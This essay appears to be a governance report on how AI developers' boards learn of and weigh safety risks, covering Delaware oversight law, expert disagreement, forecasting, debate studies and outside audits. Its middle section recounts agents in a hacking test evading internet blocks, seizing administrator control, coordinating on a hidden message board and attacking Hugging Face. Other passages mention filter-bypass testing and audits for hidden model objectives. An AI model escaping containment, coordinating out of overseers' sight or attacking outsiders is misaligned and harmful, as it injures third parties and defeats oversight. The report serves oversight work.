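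The effect of a disputed dismissal on reporting does not depend on who is right, because the remaining staff will act on what they believe happened. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed first to the Safety and Security Committee, said that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak and could not tell what was allowed. It asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A committee could go further by requiring notice before management dismisses anyone in a safety role, and by having its own lawyer read the file. If the dismissal is justified, the committee can then tell the staff so with some credibility.

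Some warnings reach the board without any of this. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian account of a Reuters investigation, cites five people familiar with the matter who say that employees' worries about weak internal security reached OpenAI's executives and board. Those worries included overly broad access to internal documents and too little checking of software tools. OpenAI replies that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems. Minutes that record each warning, who is responsible for dealing with it and when an answer is due would at least show what the directors did about it.

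Part-time directors can't follow up on all of this themselves, so the committee needs at least one or two technical people who work for it rather than for management. They could read the incident log every week, speak to engineers and check that the summaries match what they find, but they could not read everything. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long records of what individual agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, say they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

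### What Delaware law demands of directors

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a legal duty to make sure bad news can reach them. The duty is named after a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark. In 2006, as Bafus and colleagues explain, the state's supreme court set out the two ways directors can breach it. They can utterly fail to set up any reporting or control system, or they can set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring red flags.

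*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty stricter for risks that threaten a company's survival. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder sued, alleging that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no rule requiring management to report on it. Managers had received worrying reports, but nothing in the board's minutes showed that directors had heard about them. Blue Bell answered that it complied with food regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. Delaware's supreme court held that this did not show that the board had tried to monitor a "mission critical" risk, and let the case proceed. By the same reasoning, a published safety framework would not show that an AI developer's directors were checking whether anyone followed it.

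Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the main claim against them to proceed. According to the complaint, which the court had to take as true at that stage, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss safety regularly. It had no procedure requiring management to report safety problems, and no way of receiving employees' complaints about them. Management spoke to the board about safety when it chose to. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety expertise and create an ombudsman for staff.

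Such victories are rare. The judge in the original *Caremark* case called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on. Shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that directors knew they were neglecting their duty, and courts dismiss most claims before any trial. In a 2021 case over a huge data breach at the hotel company Marriott, the court said that cybersecurity increasingly called for board oversight, but it dismissed the claim. A year later it dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers. The full board had allegedly gone more than two years without discussing cybersecurity. The judge thought the reporting was poor but did not think it showed bad faith.

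*Clovis Oncology* (2019) may be the case closest to a frontier developer's situation. Clovis was a young drug company that depended heavily on one experimental medicine. Its directors allegedly did nothing after receiving reports that showed management was counting patients' responses in a way the trial's rules forbade. The court let that claim proceed. A board that receives an evaluation run on the wrong version of a model, contrary to the company's own framework, would be in a similar position.

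Bafus and colleagues (May 2026) cite no ruling that applies the duty to AI and describe such an extension only as a natural next step. They also say that directors who rely on AI tools to detect risks need not understand the algorithm, but should know what the tools check for and the criteria for reporting a risk, and should act on signs that the tools are missing risks.

Even a successful claim would address only part of the problem. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf for harm to the company, and courts have mostly applied the duty to breaches of law, not to dangerous but lawful business decisions. A model might injure many people outside the company without giving anyone grounds for such a suit. SB 53 may narrow this gap because it prohibits large developers from violating their published safety frameworks.

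### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models running as agents, which work through tasks on their own using software tools. Agents that should have been isolated from each other broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack.

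The table is based on OpenAI's technical report, which reconstructed many of these events afterwards. The third column gives only what OpenAI says its staff noticed at the time.

| Date | Event | Who noticed at the time | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training tries to get around its block on internet access and fails | No one on record | |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on a shared internal system | No one on record | |
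| 26 May | Agents reach the internet | An internal team, at about this time, which also sees agents using the message board | No decision on record |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the shared system | No one on record | |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | On-call responders, who trace it to a hacking test and find the message board | They advise that the test need not stop |
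| 4–5 July | The shared system fails and a second alert follows | Incident responders, who find the administrator-level break-in | They take the system offline and rebuild it with new restrictions |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | Those running the tests | To resume after the repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | No one on record | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | No one on record | |
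| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI staff, who do not connect it with their models | They ask, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data is affected |
| 19 July | A third alert | Incident responders | They begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had left | Incident responders | OpenAI concludes that its models were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |

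OpenAI therefore did not understand what had happened until a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim announced it, and it needed the victim's help to do so. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for the credentials to be revoked and heard that they already had been.

*OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were getting onto the internet. More precisely, one team knew this, and the technical report does not say whom that team told. The on-call responders knew about the message board on 27 June, yet OpenAI says that when the system was rebuilt on 5 and 6 July, neither the message board's existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for incident detection and response.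 After nine days, the information had not reached these leaders, who sat well below the board of directors.

The responders may have let the test continue because it was a test of hacking, and activity that looked like hacking could understandably have seemed to be the test working as intended. OpenAI admits that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", though the important alert is easier to pick out afterwards.

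Outsiders have few ways to check this account. Wijk and colleagues looked mostly at the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, and their assignment excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The report therefore contains very little about which employees knew what.

Even less is known about the Safety and Security Committee. By 27 July, a spokesperson was saying that the committee was overseeing the company's review (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). The technical report says that response teams reported regularly to executive leadership, but it mentions the committee only once, in a general description of its role, and gives no date when anyone informed the committee. The committee may have heard in May, in July before the attack,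 or only after 20 July. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose how it kept the committee informed as the incidents came to light.

OpenAI has since sped up reporting within the company. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company also replayed the July records through its new monitoring system, which alerted security staff more than 30 hours before the point when the agents had breached Hugging Face. The system's performance in September is better evidence, because a replay of a known attack is an easy test. When a model reached the internet during training that month, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

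OpenAI is also writing internal escalation triggers, which will cover attempts to get past boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. In its published plan, the company promises to clarify who may pause or restart the work, but it does not specify when someone must tell the committee.

### Which triggers would have fired

The triggers below are invented, with the benefit of hindsight, but they are general enough that a board could have adopted them in January without foreseeing anything about Hugging Face. Each requires a report to the committee's chair within 24 hours, except the trigger for restarts, which requires a report before the restart.

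| Trigger | Date it would have fired | Latest date for the chair to hear | Days before the attack began |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gets past a control meant to keep it off the internet | About 26 May | 27 May | 45 |
| Staff let a test continue after tracing a security alert to it | 27 June | 28 June | 13 |
| A model gains administrator control of a company system | 5 July | 6 July | 5 |
| Staff plan to restart a test after any of these events | Before the restart on 7 July | 7 July | 4 |
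| The company's models may have harmed an outside organisation | 20 July | 21 July | Too late |

The trigger dates depend on when staff noticed an event, not when it happened. The agents gained administrator control on 26 June, but responders did not find out until 5 July, so the event could not trigger a report before then. Better monitoring would have made that date earlier, but better reporting rules would not.

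The trigger for restarts is probably the most useful to a lay board. It alerts directors while the tests are still off, so they can ask for an explanation without anyone having to interrupt work in progress. On 6 July management could truthfully have told the chair that it had rebuilt the system and closed the weaknesses it had found. The chair could then have asked what the agents had been using the old system for, which the on-call responders had known since 27 June, and whether the agents could do it again on the new one.

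## Weighing experts who disagree

When bad news does reach a board, an executive will often dispute it, and the directors must choose between two people who both know far more than they do. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this the novice/2-expert problem. Goldman's novice has no opinions on the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them as a check, and has no time to become an expert. Goldman thought a novice could still sometimes have good reason to trust one expert more than the other, based on five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and past record.

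An invented dispute at Norvane shows how far each of them helps a board. Norvane has a model above its weapons threshold. As its rule requires, an outside team has spent six weeks trying to get the weapons-planning task past the filters, without success. A week before launch, a university group publishes a new way of getting past another company's filters. The safety lead wants six more weeks to test it. The product lead wants to launch on time because Norvane's engineers tried the new method for two days and the filters held. The rule doesn't settle the dispute, because the outside team has already done the testing it requires.

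### Arguments that directors can't follow

Any director can find out that the check took two days and who carried it out. Goldman calls such statements exoteric. A claim about whether Norvane's filters differ from the other company's in a way that matters is esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell if it is true. An expert's conclusion usually depends on esoteric statements, so directors can seldom accept it just by following the argument.

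Directors can still watch how each expert answers objections. The product lead says the published method disguises the request, but Norvane's filters also read the answer. The safety lead replies that the method can disguise the answer too, and that nobody tried this in the two-day check. If the product lead can then say only that customers are waiting, the directors can see that the point went unanswered, even though they can't judge it themselves. Goldman thinks an expert who rebuts the other's points, and whose own points go unanswered, probably knows the subject better.

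He calls this sign inconclusive and warns against reading much into quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters give them too. Product leads probably have more practice presenting to boards than safety leads do. A board can reduce that advantage by asking each side to answer the other in writing by the next morning. An expert may also bluff, since a false rebuttal sounds much like a true one to someone who can't check it. But many rebuttals include something that can be checked. Here, the log of the two-day check would show whether anyone tried disguised answers.

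### Why ten engineers may count as one

The product lead now produces a note in which ten engineers agree that the filters will hold. Goldman argues that extra experts add weight only if they would have been less likely to agree with the first expert had that expert been wrong.

Suppose the directors start with even odds that the filters can stop the new method. An engineer will say so 90% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. Her approval is therefore three times as likely if the filters work, which moves the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. The weight of a second engineer's approval depends on what he would have said once she had approved:

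weight of second approval = P(he approves, given that she did and the filters work) ÷ P(he approves, given that she did and the filters fail)

If he repeats whatever she says, both probabilities are 100%, the ratio is 1, and the directors should stay at 75%. The ratio is also 1 if he follows her 80% of the time in both cases. So if the ten engineers all relied on the same two-day check, and would have done so whether or not it was sound, their note counts as one opinion. If each had run a fully independent test, the odds would have risen to 3¹⁰ to 1, or 59,049 to 1.

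One engineer who ran a separate test and found that the filters fail would outweigh all ten. If she is as reliable as the others, she would report a failure 10% of the time when the filters work and 70% when they don't. Her objection is therefore seven times as likely if the filters fail, and it would lower the directors' confidence that the filters work from 75% to 30%. An objection changes their confidence more than an approval does because these engineers approve more often than they object.

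Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower could add evidence, for instance, by choosing carefully whom to follow. But Coady agrees that just counting experts is often a bad idea. A director can ask each of the ten how they reached their view, and the answers may show that only one of them looked at the results.

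### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because a degree or licence shows that established experts once found the holder competent. Credentials also have to be in the right subject. The product lead may have a doctorate in machine learning, while the safety lead spent ten years testing banks' computer systems by breaking into them, and that experience is closer to the question. Nobody licenses people to test AI safeguards, so directors could ask a few outside specialists to name the people they would consult about the new method, without revealing who holds which view.

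A novice can more easily find out about experts' interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This may be partly because the companies chose to study drugs they expected to look good. At Norvane, the product lead's bonus depends on the launch date, while the safety lead will be blamed if the filters fail but probably not for a six-week delay. Goldman thinks interests should count only where they clearly differ. He worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because the people a novice would ask for a second opinion also have it. If both leads own shares in Norvane, their agreement that the model should eventually be released is weaker evidence than it looks.

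An expert who stands to gain from a claim can still be right about it. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies, who have the most to gain from excitement about AI, overestimated it only slightly. Directors should therefore treat an expert's interest as a reason to check a claim, not as evidence that the opposite is true.

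### Scoring past forecasts

Goldman suggests that an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. Ordinary people in 2001 couldn't predict whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. Similarly, directors who can't judge a forecast about filters today can find out in 90 days whether it came true.

The Brier score turns such a record into a number. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For each forecast, the scorer squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, then averages the squares across all forecasts. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Before Norvane's last release, both leads had made three forecasts about the following 90 days.

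| Event | Outcome | Safety lead | Squared error | Product lead | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders get past the filters | Happened | 70% | 0.09 | 20% | 0.64 |
| A user extracts private training data | Did not happen | 40% | 0.16 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Norvane has to withdraw the model | Did not happen | 30% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.01 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.113** | | **0.218** |

The safety lead has the better score, even though the product lead was closer on two of the three events. The product lead's confident miss on the filters outweighed both. If outsiders had failed to get past the filters, the product lead would have had the better score, 0.018 to the safety lead's 0.247. Three forecasts are far too few to rank anyone, since one event can reverse the ranking. A board that wants a usable record in two years has to start collecting forecasts now, and both sides must answer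 the same questions, because easy questions produce good scores.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If someone believes that an event has probability *p* but states *q*, their expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. That protects the board only if the forecasters care about their scores. A safety lead who badly wants a delay might still say 60% while believing 30%, and if the board grants the delay, nobody will score that forecast.

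### Four questions for both sides

Directors can collect most of this evidence by asking both leads the same four questions. All the answers below are invented.

| Question | A useful answer | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| What result would change your mind? | "If the filters stop 300 disguised answers in a row, I'll support the launch." | "I'd have to see it." |
| What probability do you give, of what, and by when? | "30% that outsiders get the weapons task past the filters within 90 days of release." | "There's a real possibility of misuse." |
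| Who disagrees with you, and may we hear them? | "Two people on the filter team. They're free this afternoon." | "Everyone is on board." |
| What did you predict last time? | "70% that outsiders would get past the filters, and they did." | "We were broadly right." |

The question about what would change an expert's mind is probably the most useful of the four, because the answer may suggest a test that could settle the disagreement. If both leads accept the test with 300 disguised answers, the board can wait for the result. The question also exposes an expert whose view no evidence could change.

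*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that the kind of case Goldman's approach relies on won't reliably move anyone from doubt to a better-justified judgement. A philosopher can respond by suspending judgement, but a board has to decide before the launch date.

The board may be able to decide without knowing who is right. Suppose Norvane's directors agreed beforehand to accept a six-week delay if it would avoid at least a 5% chance of someone getting the weapons task past the filters. The safety lead puts that chance at 30% and the product lead at 3%. Even if the directors give the product lead's estimate nine times the weight, the weighted average is 5.7%, so they should delay.

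### How far apart experts are on AI risk

Norvane's leads differ by a factor of ten, but experts on the wider dangers of AI can differ by much more. The Forecasting Research Institute studies how well people predict and collects many of these estimates. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Dario Amodei of Anthropic's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades with an expert panel's much lower estimates of a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe involving AI by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. These estimates are for different events, which is one reason to ask an expert what event an estimate covers and by what date.

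Researchers who answer an identical question also disagree. In a December 2024 survey reported in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the researchers put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, another quarter put it at 25% or more, and the median was 10%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in its panel's forecasts to experts' own uncertainty and half to disagreement between them. If variation means variance, a board that consults one typical expert should widen that expert's range by about 40% to allow for the experts it didn't ask.

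Argument has done little to reduce the disagreement. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the AI experts thought extinction from AI this century much more likely than the superforecasters did, and that neither group persuaded the other much, despite incentives to share persuasive arguments.

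One possible explanation was that participants had too little time to absorb unfamiliar arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and discussion. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this narrowing came from the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public.

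Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result either, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups were waiting for different evidence. The sceptics wanted demonstrations of harmful behaviour or lethal technology, and the worried group's questions were mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. One of the best shared tests they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

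Experts in general may be less divided than these two groups, because the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped to find the worried group. The two sides were also closer on what to do than one would expect from their estimates. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". For a broader range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the worried group's was 40%.

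Scientists who collaborate with their opponents report more changes of belief. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. The sample included only scholars who had finished a project, so it probably overstates how well the method works. These scholars could also run an experiment together, which isn't possible for predictions about the year 2100.

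### What the forecasters got wrong

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. But across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon from the air.

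In the same check, participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. A good record on 90-day questions about filters therefore gives a board reason to trust an expert's next 90-day forecast, but little evidence of whether that expert is right about catastrophe.

Experts continued to underestimate progress in 2026. At the end of 2025, the institute's panel predicted the best score that any AI model would reach on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model scored 33% soon after the survey closed, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports. (A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15.)

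In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Most panellists had changed their broader views only slightly. When the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale for the second time in nine months, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

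When an expert tells a board that next year's model won't be able to do something dangerous, the directors should allow for the pattern of experts underestimating AI progress. This doesn't mean the most worried experts are right, because faster progress in ability is not the same as a higher chance of catastrophe.

Some critics object to asking for long-run probabilities at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that, unlike most forecasts, these numbers come from no validated model or method, and that a precise figure makes a guess look more rigorous than it is. The criticism does not extend to numerical forecasts in general, and one of the essay's authors advises the institute's expert panel. A board can accept much of this argument and still ask for numbers. Directors will soon be able to compare the 30% forecast from Norvane's safety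 lead with what happens. An expert's estimate of a 15% chance of losing control of AI may still be useful for showing how worried that expert is, but directors shouldn't use it in calculations as if it were a measurement.

### Experiments with lay judges

To find ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, researchers have tested whether laypeople judge better after hearing two informed sides argue. Akbir Khan and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two language models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges couldn't read the story, but they saw short quotations that software had checked against the text. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor the debate. When weaker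 language models acted as judges, debate raised their accuracy from 48% to 76%.

A board more often hears one side, in a management paper, than a debate between experts. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Julian Michael and colleagues, 2023) compared the two formats using human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases.

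In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on judges who already held strong opinions. The judges assessed claims about COVID-19 after hearing either two AI advisers argue or one adviser alone. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% overall, but helped judges with mainstream beliefs much more than sceptics.

Other experiments have failed. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short written debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (2025), Gabriel Recchia and colleagues told people that an AI system was correct most of the time but not always, which is close to the position of a board whose management is usually right. They then tested simple ways of helping people check the system's answers, and none had an overall advantage. In one study,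 showing arguments for both answers did help when the system was wrong. In another, people who researched an answer online became more confident in it even when it was wrong.

The successful experiments also gave judges advantages that directors lack. One of the two answers was always correct, but both of Norvane's leads may be wrong. Both debaters had read the whole story, and neither had authority over the other. In a company, the product lead may have seen sales figures that the safety lead hasn't, and the chief executive may already have taken a side.

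A board can still copy some of the conditions. It can give both leads the same test logs and have someone who works for neither of them check every quotation against the logs. If only one executive has prepared a paper, the directors can ask the best-informed opponent to write a second one of equal length. The evidence suggests this will help most when the dispute depends on what a document contains. There is much less reason to expect a benefit when the dispute depends on technical reasoning that nobody in the room can check.

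### When Delaware law protects directors who rely on experts

Under section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information and opinions from its officers, employees and board committees. They are also protected when they rely on outside experts who were chosen for the company with reasonable care, on matters they reasonably believe are within those experts' competence. The section has no rule for choosing between experts who disagree. A director who heard both of Norvane's leads, asked questions and honestly found the product lead more convincing would probably be protected, even if the filters later failed.

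The protection is weaker for directors who barely listened. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. Delaware's supreme court held that they could not rely on this talk as a report, because the law requires "good faith, not blind, reliance". A year later Delaware allowed companies to exempt directors from damages for carelessness, so shareholders seeking damages from a director now usually have to prove something worse, such as bad faith.

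In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the same court listed ways for shareholders to overcome the defence. For example, they can show that the directors did not actually rely on the expert, that they relied on the expert in bad faith, or that the problem was so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised. If Norvane's directors knew that the safety lead objected and chose not to hear why, they would find it harder to argue that they relied on the product lead in good faith.

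Directors with relevant expertise may get less protection. In a 2004 case about the sale of Emerging Communications, a Delaware court held one director liable partly because he specialized in valuing such companies and had strong reason to know the price was unfair, even though the board's financial adviser had called it fair. A machine-learning specialist on a safety committee could face similar liability for approving a release based on an evaluation with a flaw that any specialist should have noticed.

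## Commissioning and reading outside assessments

When a board's own experts disagree, or all report to the same chief executive, it can ask outsiders to examine the evidence. Directors will learn most if they choose the assessor themselves, decide what question the assessment should answer before testing starts, and receive the report at the same time as management. Even then, a clean result from a good test is weaker evidence of safety than most people would guess, and a second clean result may add no further evidence. These choices became more pressing in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

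### What to ask for

People use "audit" for several different jobs, and a board that commissions the wrong one can get good work that doesn't answer its question. In the table, Norvane, the invented developer, wants to release a model that exceeds the company's weapons threshold.

| Assessment | What Norvane's board could request | What directors can learn | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of the model | "Try to get the weapons-planning task past the filters." | What the model did under the testers' conditions | What a more skilled or patient attacker could get from it |
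| Audit of controls | "Check that staff ran every required test, and that the filters cover every request." | Whether the company followed its own rules | Whether the rules are strict enough |
| Review of the company's risk report | "Does the evidence support management's conclusion that the risk is low?" | Where the reasoning is weak or the evidence thin | Anything the company didn't collect or didn't show |
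| Safety case | "Set out the whole argument for release, with evidence for each step." | Which claims the decision depends on | Whether those claims are true |

The audit of controls is the easiest for a lay board to use. A typical finding would be that staff ran 41 of the 59 required attempts, which an auditor can establish without knowing how dangerous the model is. But a company could pass such an audit perfectly even if it set its threshold so high that no model would ever cross it.

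Reviews of risk reports are easier to misread. The research organisation METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, and much of the evidence it weighed came from Anthropic. For a pilot review in 2025, the company gave METR internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR (2026) also read the unredacted report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and judged whether Anthropic had good reasons for its redactions to the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal survey on the use of its models. A director who hears that METR reviewed a report should not assume that METR repeated the tests behind it.

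A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The company normally writes it, and outsiders then look for the weakest step. British law has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Norvane might argue in its safety case that its release is safe because the filters cover every route to the model, they stop the weapons task even when someone disguises it, no employee can switch them off alone, and nobody can steal the model and run it without the filters.

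Directors can use such a document without following all the evidence, because they can see that the argument fails if any of the four claims is false. If they are 90% confident in each claim, and the claims are independent, they should be only about 66% confident that all four are true (0.9⁴). They can then ask the outside assessor to examine the claim they trust least.

A safety case can also turn into paperwork that defends a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died, although the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. To guard against this, a board could pay one team to argue that an AI system is unsafe.

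### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on how to hire an assessor comes from pollution audits of factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly outside audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for some plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

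All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. In each region, the researchers randomly selected half for a new audit system with four parts. Each plant had to use a randomly assigned auditor. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit. An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings, and each reading had a 20% chance of being checked. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

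Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do so, a fall of 23 percentage points. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the dirtiest plants cutting the most. Auditors who worked under both systems at once showed the same improvement in their audits under the new one, so it didn't come from hiring more honest people.

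Under Gujarat's old system, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, which was less than a proper one cost for most of them. The researchers concluded that auditors often weren't taking all the measurements, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose the right to work if they cheated. Each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a plant had to change auditors after three years. Directors can check whether an assessment is priced too low to be thorough by asking a rival firm what the work should cost and how long it should take.

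Because the researchers introduced the four changes together, nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply in other sectors. A second person can measure a chimney's emissions again within weeks, but there is no similarly direct way to measure how dangerous an AI model is.

Norvane's safety committee could still copy much of the design. It could choose the assessor at random from three competent firms, set the fee before anyone sees a result, and pay another team to repeat a random tenth of the tests. But Norvane would still be paying the assessor, and a firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

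An assessor can also depend on a company without taking its money. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Of the 15 model evaluations METR lists, it carried out 12 in partnership with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese models that anyone can download. If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR could still test the models that company sells to the public but could no longer see what the company uses internally.

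### Access, time and the right to publish

An assessor who tests only the version that customers get will struggle to tell whether the model can't do a task or is refusing to do it. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) also received a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. A board can write access to both into the assessor's contract.

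What an assessor can discover also depends on how much access it gets. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. One experiment with four teams can't show how often limited access will cause a failure, but a board could use the same method to test an assessor before relying on it.

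Testing the finished model may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, and others depend on how well its staff monitor the model. Apollo, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, wanted to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, but the timing of the July attack supports its argument.

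Companies also tend to allow too little time. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident was planned as a two-day visit but took six days over three visits. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the investigators got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Under the contract, the assessment period should therefore start when the assessor has the data it asked for, and the board shouldn't announce a launch date before then.

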